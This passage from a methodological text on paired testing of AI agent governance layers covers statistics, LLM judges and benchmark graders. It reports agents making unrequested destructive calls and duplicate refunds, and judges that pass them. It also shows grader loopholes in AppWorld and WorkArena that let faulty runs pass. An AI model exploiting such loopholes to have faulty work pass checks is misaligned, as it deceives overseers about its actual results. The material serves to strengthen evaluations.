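The layer lowers completion by 6 points and double payments by 13. To combine the two, the shop could put a price on each failure. A double payment costs it 80 dollars, but the cost of a missing refund is harder to estimate because it includes a support call and perhaps a lost customer. If a missing refund costs 20 dollars, the total is 1,300 dollars on the direct path and 640 on the governed path. If it costs 100 dollars, the totals are 1,700 and 2,560. For the same runs, the layer saves money only if a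 missing refund costs less than about 55 dollars.

Published results can show the same reversal. In *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that control robots, one system scored 0.944 for governance and completed 69.6% of its tasks. Another scored 0.723 and completed 89.6%. On a 100-point scale, the first system leads 82.0 to 81.0 if the two measures have equal weight, but the second leads 83.8 to 77.9 if completion counts double.

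A tester who needs a single score should also publish the separate outcomes and show which scoring choices change the verdict. When Sharma varied three costs in the *FinalityBench* scoring, the full ranking of programs stayed the same in only 20 of 45 settings, though the most cautious program always beat the other ordinary programs. The tester also has to say whose costs count, because in the hotel market much of the buyers' gain was money that the seller lost.

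### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

A judge that reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply would give D = 0 in the refund example. Mohammadi measured how misleading such a judge can be, using a simulated support desk and a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure. To create each faulty run, Mohammadi made one change to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check, and executed the changed list of calls in a fresh environment. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, and each could be compared with the correct run it came from, its clean parent.

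In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply matched the clean parent's character for character. A model with 14 billion parameters that was given only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the clean parents exactly as often. Its flags depended on the type of request. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund and none of 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly passed the case to a person for certain reasons.

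When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, the model flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The model was much worse at checking the reply. In another 50 runs, the reply contained one of four invented promises. The model flagged an invented voucher in all 8 runs that had one, but flagged the other three promises in only 1 of 42 runs. It did not flag a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no step mentioned one.

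Injected faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a model drove the agent, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops.

Of the 200 faults with an unchanged reply, 75 would be visible in the account because the agent had refunded the wrong amount. In the other 125, the outcome was correct but the agent had made a mistake along the way, such as paying an eligible customer without checking eligibility. If a layer is supposed to enforce such checks, the tester needs a record of the calls as well as the final state. The tools should produce that record because both paths use them.

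### The same runs with different gaps

Two reasonable definitions of success can give different results. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used existing recordings of two web agents, one using Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 300 shared tasks. A model called Astra judged the same recordings twice under different instructions, first deciding whether the agent had probably succeeded, and then whether the recording supported the claim that it had.

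| Question | Qwen | Claude | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent probably succeed? | 18.33% | 26.67% | 8.33 points |
| Does the recording support success? | 13.17% | 14.50% | 1.33 points |

The lead shrank by 7 points (95% interval 3.7 to 10.5), although nobody had rerun either agent. With other judges or additional screenshots, it shrank by 1.2 to 3.7 points, and some of those changes could be due to chance. Allowing the judge to answer "unresolved" helps explain the 7-point drop. Astra marked 23.2% of Claude's runs unresolved, compared with 12.7% of Qwen's, so the treatment of unclear cases affected Claude more.

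A governance layer could cause a similar difference. If it reads the account back and writes the result into the transcript, governed runs contain more evidence than direct ones. A judge that requires evidence might then score the governed runs higher even when the outcomes are equal. Giving the judge the final state of both runs avoids this.

Evaluators still need to choose a definition when they use human labels. On the same 300 tasks, Claude led by 10.67 points according to human experts and by 0.67 points according to the benchmarks' own automatic checks.

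Grading each agent more accurately can also make the comparison between them less accurate. In one case, the judge underestimated Qwen's success rate by 6.50 points and Claude's by 5.83, measured against the automatic checks. These errors nearly cancelled, so Claude's lead was only 0.67 points too high. A statistical correction made both errors smaller, but it left Qwen's rate 1.52 points too low and Claude's 5.37 points too high, so Claude's lead was 6.89 points too high. For a paired test, the tester should therefore check the judge's error in D by having people grade both runs of some randomly chosen pairs.

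### Side effects that pass the check

Programs that read the final state can miss effects too. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) counts a result as correct only if the required changes were made (the postcondition) and nothing else changed (the frame condition). Abrich tested the two benchmarks' grading programs by taking correct runs and adding one mistake to each run.

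The programs handled the postcondition well. AppWorld's program rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. But when Abrich repeated the last change in a correct run, AppWorld accepted the duplicate in all six tasks built from two of its templates. In one of these tasks, the agent asks coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. The program matched each new request to a person but didn't count the requests, so a second request to the same coworker passed. A tester who used this task to test a layer that blocks duplicates would get D = 0, because both runs would pass. With a count added to the checks for each template, AppWorld rejected all six duplicates and still accepted every correct run.

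In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms, the grading program accepted all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. The benchmark detects such changes but stores the warning in the web page, and submitting the form usually loads a new page before the program checks for it. Storing the warning elsewhere fixed this in all 12 runs that Abrich tested with an extra field.

Some graders also penalise caution. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares the final state of a simulated service with the state that a reference solution leaves. Extra calls don't lower the score if the final state is the same, so an agent can delete a file and recreate it without penalty. But an agent that asks before deleting a file fails, because the simulated user never answers. This grading would penalise any layer that asks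 for confirmation, such as the one that waits for the customer's approval before a refund.

The two researchers rescored existing runs, counting a run as a failure if it made a destructive call that nobody had requested or made the same change twice. On the basic tasks, the score of the leading model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. In new runs with a simulated user who answers questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average across all the tasks, while models that rarely ask questions gained little or nothing.

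A tester can check for such errors before the main study by taking three correct runs and repeating a refund in the first, changing another customer's record in the second, and adding a harmless request for confirmation to the third. The grader should reject the first two and accept the third.

### Consequences outside the simulator

A grader can only score effects that the simulator produces. *FinalityBench* uses invented costs and delays, and Sharma never contacted a real payment processor. The support desk has a different gap, because its outcome check ignores the agent's reply to the customer. An agent that makes the correct refund but also promises a voucher counts as correct, though a real shop might have to honour the promise. The tester can close this gap by also grading messages to customers as effects.

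An omission distorts D only if the missing consequence differs between the arms. Leaving out an email that both runs send once doesn't change D. But if a simulated supervisor approves every governed refund instantly and at no cost, the test leaves out time and expense that only the governed path would incur. The tester should list such omissions and estimate the ones that depend on the path. Here, multiplying the number of approvals by the time each takes would give a rough estimate of the missing time.

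### When to read the account

Effects can also occur after the agent has finished. Suppose the payment service pays each refund 60 seconds after the request. The direct agent requests the refund at second 5 and again at second 15. On the governed path, the layer has recorded the first request and blocks the second.

| Time of reading | Direct account | Governed account | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 20 | 0 dollars | 0 dollars | 0 |
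| Second 70 | 80 dollars | 80 dollars | 0 |
| Second 80 | 160 dollars | 80 dollars | 1 |

Only the last reading shows the double payment. Reading each account when its agent stops would be worse, because a layer often makes runs longer. If the direct agent requests one refund and stops at second 20, its account shows nothing yet. If a layer only keeps the governed agent waiting until second 80, the governed agent's account shows 80 dollars. D would be 1, although both customers receive the same refund at the same time.

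The tester should therefore read both accounts at the same simulated time, late enough for every pending effect to arrive. *FinalityBench* runs its world for 20 minutes after the shipping deadline, which leaves time for some customers to dispute a charge. If an effect can still be pending at that time, the tester should report that run as unresolved.

A late reading of the state can miss effects that have since disappeared. *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, grades the whole sequence of screens because later screens may overwrite the decisive information. In the refund test, an agent might refund the customer twice and then take one payment back. The final balance would be right, but the customer would have had an unexplained withdrawal. The payment service's list of transactions shows both payments and the withdrawal, so the tester should save that list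 along with the balance.

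## Estimating the effect from pairs

Each graded pair gives one difference D, and the average of D over all pairs estimates the layer's effect. Different scenarios, or another run of the same ones, would give a slightly different average, so the tester also has to estimate how much the average could vary by chance.

### When pairing helps

Call the outcomes Y_g on the governed path and Y_d on the direct path. The variance of an outcome is its average squared distance from its mean. If g and d are the distances of Y_g and Y_d from their means in one pair, D is g − d away from its own mean, and

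(g − d)² = g² + d² − 2gd.

Averaging over pairs gives

Var(D) = Var(Y_g) + Var(Y_d) − 2 Cov(Y_g, Y_d).

The covariance is the average of gd, which is positive when both paths tend to do well or badly on the same scenarios. With n independent pairs, the average of D has variance Var(D)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and for large n an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate covers the true effect about 95% of the time.

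If the arms run on separate scenarios, the covariance between their outcomes is zero. When both arms have the same variance, pairing therefore multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes.

| Correlation | Variance compared with unpaired runs | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | Some scenarios are hard on both paths |
| 0 | 100% | Scenarios are equally hard and each run has its own luck |
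| −0.5 | 150% | Conditions that help one path hurt the other |

In the earlier example of a ten-second outage, the two arms' outcomes are slightly negatively correlated, because each path's request fails in 10% of pairs but no single outage hits both. D is 1 or −1 in 20% of pairs and averages 0, so its variance is 0.20. With separate outages for each arm, the variance would be 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Pairing makes the estimate slightly less precise here, but the paired interval is still correct.

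Udit Sharma's *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* shows how large the gain from pairing can be, using a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns a tax policy. In one of two versions, the government can also pay every household a universal basic income. The study trained and evaluated both versions on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in total. The two versions' results correlated at between 0.681 and 0.993, depending on the outcome and the government's goal.

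When the government aimed for both growth and equality, the basic income lowered the wealth Gini by 0.039. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one household has nearly all of it.) The correlation between paired outcomes was 0.963, and the paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gives an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. This interval is about 4.6 times as wide, and an unpaired design would need about 21 times as many runs to match the paired interval's width.

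Pairing helped less when the government aimed only for growth. The correlation for the wealth Gini was 0.681, the paired interval was only 1.7 times narrower than the unpaired one, and both intervals included zero. Correlations in agent tests will often be even lower, because a tester who rents a model usually can't fix its random draws.

### Two hundred refund pairs

An invented test of 200 refund scenarios, with one run per path, has these results:

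| | Governed succeeds | Governed fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct succeeds | 164 | 6 |
| Direct fails | 18 | 12 |

The success rate is 85% on the direct path and 91% on the governed path, so the effect is 6 percentage points. This equals (18 − 6)/200 because pairs with equal outcomes have a difference of zero.

D² is 1 in the 24 discordant pairs and 0 in the others, so its average is 0.12. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The standard error is √(0.1164/200), or 2.4 points, and the interval is 6 ± 4.7 points, which excludes zero. Ignoring the pairing in the same data would give a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.2094 and an interval of 6 ± 6.3 points, which includes zero.

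McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs favour one path more than chance would explain. If the layer had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either path, like a coin toss. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses is 0.0113. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives p = 0.023. This is the exact form of the test, which is safer than the usual approximation when there are few discordant pairs.

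The test ignores the 176 pairs with equal outcomes, so p does not measure the size of the effect. A split of 18 to 6 among 2,000 pairs would give the same p but an effect of only 0.6 percentage points. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that change their answers when users object, reports a similar case. For one model, two kinds of objection changed the answer at rates less than a percentage point apart, but the discordant questions split at odds of 0.30 to 1.

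When a test has few discordant pairs, nearly all of them must favour the same path for the result to be statistically significant. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) had an agent reconfigure a simulated computer network, either by typing raw commands or by sending structured requests to software that carried them out. The agent failed on all six seeds with raw commands and succeeded on all six with structured requests, so p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. Five out of five would give 0.0625, so no test with fewer than six discordant pairs can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compares how well a model and people notice faults in recordings, reports several comparisons with this 5-to-0 split and treats them as too small to be conclusive.

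For this reason, *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, reports the number of discordant pairs along with p. In one comparison, it uses an unpaired test because the two arms ran the same tasks in separate episodes. This is cautious, but the results could still be paired by task, which would remove the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others for both arms.

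### Disagreement between identical arms

When the runs don't share the model's random draws, the six pairs in which only the governed run failed don't identify six customers whom the layer harmed. If a layer changes nothing and the agent succeeds in 80% of runs of every scenario, only the governed run fails in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, and only the other run fails in another 16%. A test of 200 pairs would therefore contain about 32 apparent harms and 32 apparent rescues.

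The tester can measure this noise with a same-arm control, which runs the same path twice on each scenario with the same snapshot and faults. The control can also reveal problems with the test bench. For example, if the second direct run does consistently better than the first, the first may have left something behind that affected the second.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs under identical conditions as a control for an agent that makes decisions about invented patients. They ran each of 16 cases ten times and compared every pair of runs within a case. The decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons overall, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither vendor nor model size explained the ranking. Testers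 therefore need to measure the rate for their own agent and settings.

The same researchers show how little a real effect adds to the disagreement between arms. In any one scenario,

disagreement between arms = average disagreement within the arms + δ²,

where δ is the difference between the two success probabilities. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the direct path and 90% on the governed path, the direct path disagrees with itself in 32% of pairs and the governed path in 18%. Their average is 25%, and δ² adds 1 point, so the arms disagree in 26% of pairs. This is less than the direct path's disagreement with itself. A tester who ran the control only on the direct path could wrongly conclude that the layer does nothing.

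The direction of the disagreements is much more informative. In this example, the governed run succeeds and the direct run fails in 18% of pairs, while the reverse happens in 8%. McNemar's test compares these two kinds of disagreement, so one run per path in each scenario is enough to test for an average effect across independent scenarios. Judging the effect in one particular scenario takes repeated runs on both paths.

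A test of direction can still miss effects that cancel out, such as when a layer makes some kinds of refund succeed and as many others fail. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which tests shortcuts in model-serving software, therefore checks both the average accuracy and the number of changed answers. Two configurations that store numbers in an 8-bit format passed the accuracy check but changed more answers than the same-arm control could explain.

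The control is noisy too. In *Exact on Paper*, three restarts of the same unchanged server disagreed with one another on 25 to 62 questions (0.74% to 1.83%). When the two restarts that disagreed least were used as the reference, the third failed the check although nothing had changed, so the paper recommends at least three repeats of the reference. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) had only two runs, and 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between them. It notes that two runs aren't enough to tell whether this is the usual rate or the provider's service was worse during one of them.

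### More scenarios or more repeats

Repeating a scenario averages out the model's noise but not the differences between scenarios. Let t be the spread (standard deviation) of the layer's true effect across scenarios, and s the spread of outcomes when the agent repeats one scenario on one path. With K runs per arm, each arm's average has variance s²/K, so the difference between the arms has variance 2s²/K. Over N scenarios, the estimated effect has variance

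t²/N + 2s²/(NK).

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has s = √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A layer that turns certain failure into certain success in one scenario out of ten, and does nothing in the rest, has t = 0.3. Using these two values for illustration:

| Scenarios (N) | Runs per arm (K) | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 4 | 800 | 0.041 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 0.032 |

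With a budget of 800 runs, running 400 scenarios once under each path gives a more precise estimate than running 100 scenarios four times under each. With 100 scenarios, the standard error can't fall below 0.03 however many repeats are run, because the variance term t²/N doesn't depend on K, the number of repeats.

However, writing scenarios also costs money. If writing one costs as much as c runs, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from K = (s/t)√c repeats. With the values above and a writing cost of nine runs per scenario, K is four. The tester also needs at least two runs per arm in some scenarios to estimate s and t separately.

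The second term is based on the assumption that each run has its own model noise, so sharing that noise across runs through the Gumbel-max trick can shrink the term. Without this sharing, the term can be large. In the hotel market, it made up about half of the total variation.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and usually found more noise between repeated answers than between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. In a governance test, both arms use the same model, which favours repeats. But a layer that acts in only a few scenarios can have a large t, which favours more scenarios.

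Setting the temperature to 0 to remove s can increase the spread between scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of these chances is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half, so the variance triples to 1/4.

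The tester can also use the formulas to choose the size of the test. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect E with one run per arm, the number of pairs is about

7.85 × (q − E²)/E²,

where q is the expected share of discordant pairs. With q = 0.12, an effect of 6 points takes about 254 pairs and an effect of 3 points about 1,040. The invented test with 200 pairs would detect a true effect of 6 points only about 70% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can do this calculation by simulation when the two arms find the same items hard.

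Without a power calculation, a test that finds no effect provides little evidence that there is none. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) measures whether a reviewing model improves the tests that another model writes. It made no power calculation beforehand, so it reports one result as "no effect detectable at this design's power" rather than as no effect.

### Runs that repeat the same evidence

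A large number of runs can provide little evidence. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,160 runs on three small systems that update business records, share files between agents and publish maps. Each system had 12 families of scenarios, such as an interrupted update or a wrong identifier. The researchers ran ten versions of each family, with different names, values or files, in six arms. The arms included a simple baseline, checks on the information used, controls on how steps run, and the checks and controls together. A script proposed all the actions, so the test involved no language model.

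In every arm, all ten versions of a family had the same kind of outcome. This shows that changing a name or value doesn't matter, but the ten versions are not separate tests of the design. Huang and colleagues count the 36 families instead of the 2,160 runs.

Counting versions instead of families greatly changes the result of a significance test. In the business system, the baseline completed 2 of the 12 families, and the system with both protections completed 9. If the 2 are among the 9, there are seven discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.016. Counting each version of a family separately would give 70 discordant pairs and p = 2 × 10⁻²¹. The researchers report no p-values, and even 0.016 would be hard to interpret because they chose the families by hand instead of drawing them from real tasks.

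They also included a same-arm control, a copy of the full version under another name. It gave the same results as the full version on all 360 inputs, as it should in a system without randomness.

Scenarios can also be partly dependent. Suppose the 200 refund pairs come from 20 templates with ten scenarios each. If the correlation between the values of D within a template is r, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1)r. With r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the interval becomes 6 ± 9.1 points, so the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

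One way to allow for similarities between pairs from the same template is to resample whole templates. With 20 templates, the tester draws 20 at random with replacement and recalculates the effect using all the pairs from each template drawn. The spread of results over several thousand draws gives the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions together with their paraphrases in this way. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

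A breakdown by group can also reveal the problem. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, 64 of the 105 discordant pairs for one hypothesis came from a single program under test. The pooled test treats these pairs as independent, but the study also reports each program separately, so readers can see how much the pooled result depends on one program.

### Harms that never occurred

If no harm occurs on either path, every D is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if the result were certain. The tester instead needs an upper bound on the rate of harm. As with a replay certificate, the 95% upper bound after n harmless runs is the rate h at which the chance of no harm in n runs, (1 − h)ⁿ, is 5%. For large n, this is roughly 3/n.

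| Harmless runs | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Bracciale and colleagues found no damage to other customers' services with any of their interfaces, in groups of 4 to 20 runs. They call the study a pilot and estimate that it would take several hundred runs to claim a damage rate below 1%. Network operators want a rate of about 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 runs without damage to show. The result is also weak evidence about the interfaces, because the simulated network kept customers' services separate on every path.

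*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to certification. A system that causes harm in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without causing any, and it takes 299 trials to bring that chance below 5%. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports this problem in an exam for robot skills, which required at least 95 successes and no safety aborts in 100 runs. One version of a skill for placing a phone on a stand passed with no aborts, while another failed because it had one.

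The bound assumes that the trials are independent. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) ensures this by drawing a new request and a new set of tools for every trial. Running ten refund scenarios 30 times each doesn't give 300 independent trials. If harm depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to that from ten trials, which gives an upper bound of 26%.

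Showing that a layer prevents a rare harm takes even more runs, because the test needs at least six discordant pairs. If harm occurs in 1% of direct runs and the layer prevents all of it, 600 pairs would contain six such cases on average, but nearly half the tests of that size would contain fewer. Injecting the fault that leads to the harm makes such cases common enough to study, but then the result applies only to runs with that fault.

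### Striking cases and several outcomes

Readers will notice the scenarios with the largest differences, but some of those differences will be due to chance. For example, suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the layer has no effect. In a test of 200 scenarios with four runs per arm, the governed path will still have at least three more successes than the other path in about two scenarios, and at least three fewer in about two others.

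The tester can use such cases to form hypotheses about what the layer does, then estimate the effect from new runs. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* reran its four most borderline skills on 300 new layouts. The new results supported two of the verdicts, suggested that a third was due to bad luck, and left the fourth inconclusive. With six runs per case, the models tested by Bellibatlu and colleagues seemed to fall into two groups that were unreliable on different decisions. The groups disappeared after five of the six models were given four more runs per case.

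Testing several outcomes makes a false positive more likely. The table in the previous section lists six outcomes. If the layer has no effect and the six tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is up to 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The simplest protection is to name one main outcome beforehand and treat the rest as supporting information.

If all six matter equally, the tester can use Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The refund test's p of 0.023 is good evidence if completion was the main outcome, but if it is the smallest of six, the correction raises it to 0.138. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison the tester ran, including those a report might leave out. In the study of recorded voices, 2 of 48 paired comparisons gave p below 0.05. Chance alone could produce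 up to 2.4 such results on average, so *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* treats individual results as hypotheses to confirm.

### Missing runs

A few crashed runs can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the refund test had eight more pairs in which the direct run succeeded and the governed run crashed. Leaving these pairs out gives the original effect of 6 points, with p = 0.023. Counting the crashes as failures raises the number of pairs in which only the direct run succeeded from 6 to 14, compared with 18 in which only the governed run succeeded. The effect is then 1.9 points, with p of about 0.6. Counting the crashes as successes gives 5.8 points. Reporting this range shows readers how much the estimate depends on the crashed runs.

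If the layer caused the crashes, they are failures of the governed path and belong in the total effect. If the test bench caused them, the tester can rerun both arms of those pairs under the rule for broken runs. The log should record every rerun. Bellibatlu and colleagues retried unusable answers from four of their models once, at a temperature of 0.2, but didn't log the retries in their main runs, so they can't say how many results came from the different temperature.

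Runs that hit a limit cause a similar problem for measures of resource use. In the network test, the agent used about 375,000 tokens per run with raw commands, nine times as many as with structured requests. But every run with raw commands stopped at the 40-step limit without finishing the task. The figure should therefore be reported as the tokens used in a failed attempt under that limit, not the tokens needed to complete the task.

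### Fixing the analysis in advance

Many of these choices can change the conclusion, so the tester should make them before seeing any results. The plan should name the estimand, the main outcome, the unit that counts as independent, the number of pairs and the rule for missing runs. It should also state when the tester will look at the results. Someone who tests after 50, 100, 150 and 200 pairs, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will wrongly find an effect in about 13% of experiments where there is none.

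A plan can include more than one analysis if it specifies which one determines the conclusion. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* declared three analyses beforehand. The deciding analysis pooled all the programs, another left out one unusual program that would have dominated the total, and the third treated each program separately.

A trial run helps find mistakes in the plan while it can still change. Huang and colleagues found in theirs that they were counting some runs as correct even though the system had reported failure. They fixed their definition of correct, then recorded the code, scenarios and arms in a file before the main run. Because they kept that file themselves instead of registering it publicly, outsiders have to trust them that it was written first.

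Later changes to the plan are acceptable if readers can see them. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* publishes its plan with a log of deviations and labels the results for models added later as exploratory. Its analysis program also went through the questions in a different order on each run, which moved the significance thresholds by up to 0.02 even though the seed was fixed. Sorting the questions first solved this. Running the finished analysis twice on the same data would reveal a similar fault in a test of a governance layer.

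## What a paired result says about deployment

A paired test estimates the effect of one version of a layer on one agent, on one set of scenarios and under one fault plan. But the shop that paid for the test wants to know how many of next quarter's refunds will turn out differently if it installs the layer. The confidence interval accounts for chance in the runs and in the choice of scenarios, but not for differences between the test bench and the shop's own customers, payment service and staff.

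### The same effects with another mix of faults

Part of the gap arises because the bench and the deployed system encounter each kind of scenario in different proportions. For example, the bench tests the layer that blocks every repeated refund request without checking the account on 100 scenarios of each of three kinds. The shop could use payment service A or B, each of which has a fault in 10% of refunds.

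| Kind of refund | Effect of the layer | Share on the bench | Share with A | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | −2 points | 33.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Reply lost after the payment | +60 points | 33.3% | 8% | 3% |
| Request lost before the payment | −40 points | 33.3% | 2% | 7% |
| **Average effect** | | **+6.0 points** | **+2.2 points** | **−2.8 points** |

Each average is the sum of each effect times its share. For A, this is 0.90 × (−2) + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × (−40) = 2.2. The layer does well on the bench and helps a shop that uses A, but harms a shop that uses B.

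Reweighting also changes the precision. If 4, 64 and 44 of the 100 pairs of each kind are discordant, the bench average is 6.0 ± 5.1 points, but the estimate for A is 2.2 ± 3.6, a range that includes zero. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the refunds without a fault, because they make up 90% of the shop's work. With 1,000 of those pairs instead of 100, and the same proportions, the estimate would be 2.2 ± 1.4.

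To find its own shares of lost requests and lost replies, the shop has to compare its log with the payment provider's records. The log shows a timeout in both cases, and only the provider's records show whether money moved. The comparison would also show whether a fault plan uses unrealistic rates.

Reweighting works only if the layer has the same effect on each kind of refund in the shop as in the tests, and it can't estimate the effect on kinds of refund that the tests lack. Taking scenarios from real work helps. *AlphaEval* (2026) built 94 tasks from the requirements of companies that use agents in their core business. It adds that tests of agents in live use have to keep changing, unlike a benchmark that developers build once.

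### A narrow interval around an assumption

If a simulator assumes how well a layer that checks an agent's actions works, more runs can't correct that assumption. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a layer that decides how closely to check each action an agent proposes. The layer can let the action through, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or send it to a person for approval. The choice depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much damage it could do, whether it can be undone, and how many resources the check needs.

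The simulator gives each kind of check a fixed multiplier, the share of errors that remain after it. The multipliers are 0.42 for verification, 0.15 for the sandbox and 0.04 for approval, and the researchers call them "assumed constants". Every layer compared uses the same random number for a given action. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of failing and its random number is 0.10. Without a check, it fails because 0.10 is below 0.20. With verification, the chance of failure is 0.42 × 20% = 8.4%, so the same action succeeds because 0.10 is above 0.084.

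With 20 seeds and 120,000 test actions per seed, this pairing gives very precise results. A layer that looks only at the chance of error left 14.75% of tasks with at least one seriously harmful error, compared with 7.02% for CASEL. The paired difference is −7.73 points, with a 95% interval from −7.87 to −7.60. But when the researchers made every check half as effective, the rates rose to 24.3% and 21.0%, a difference of only 3.3 points. Changing that one assumption moved the result by 4.4 points, far more than the roughly 0.14 points that the interval extends on either side.

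A further test added a kind of error that the main simulation left out, and this had a similar effect. The user's intention was unclear in 10% of actions, so even a correctly executed call could be wrong. CASEL's harm rate was 19.1% without clarifying questions and 8.4% with them, but the simulation was set up so that a question removes 95% of these errors.

In every variation of the assumptions that the researchers report, CASEL did better than the layer that uses only the chance of error, so that ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. They say the simulation ranks rules for allocating checks but does not establish how well any of them works in deployment. They plan to estimate the multipliers from real checks on existing benchmarks. A team could do the same for its own layer by giving the verifier actions that are known to be wrong and counting how many it fails to catch.

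### When the simulated service is too simple

A simulated payment service may leave out consequences that the real one has. One way to check whether this affects the result is to replace only the service, for example with the payment provider's own test environment, and keep the agent, layer and scenarios fixed. If the average D changes, the result depends on the simulator.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* includes this step in what it calls an Agentic Living Lab, a long-lived test facility where the people affected help set the goals and real incidents become new scenarios. In its constructed example, an agent plans factory production. The agent's schedule satisfies the business rules but breaks a temperature limit once a physical model replaces the simple simulation of a machine. The agent has not changed, so the first result held only for the simpler simulation.

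Each such replacement comes with a list of what else changed, including timing, what the agent can observe, who holds authority and which actions can be undone. If a replacement changes the definition of success, the two results can't be compared. The paper reports no experiments, so it is still unknown how often conclusions change in this way.

According to the same paper, a fork from a frozen state does not establish causation by itself, and that still applies here. A fork from a reconstructed event is also limited by the reconstruction. If a shop rebuilds a double payment from its logs and runs the governed path from there, it learns only what would have happened in the rebuilt version.

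### Models, customers and agents that change

A model update can make a layer more or less useful. If the new version of the refund agent reads the account before retrying, the layer has fewer double payments to prevent. The shop can detect this by running a fixed set of pairs after every update. It must run both arms of each pair, because a better score on the governed path alone could come entirely from the better agent.

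Customers may adapt as well. If refunds above 100 dollars need approval, some customers will learn to split a 150-dollar claim in two. A simulated customer won't do this unless someone programs it to, but the shop can check whether claims just below the limit become more common after it installs the layer.

When a test uses a simulated customer, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* recommends repeating it with one who behaves differently, such as an impatient customer instead of a patient one. If a layer helps with one customer and hurts with the other, its effect depends on the simulation. Even if the results agree, both simulated customers could be unlike real people, so a smaller comparison with real customers or their recorded decisions is also useful.

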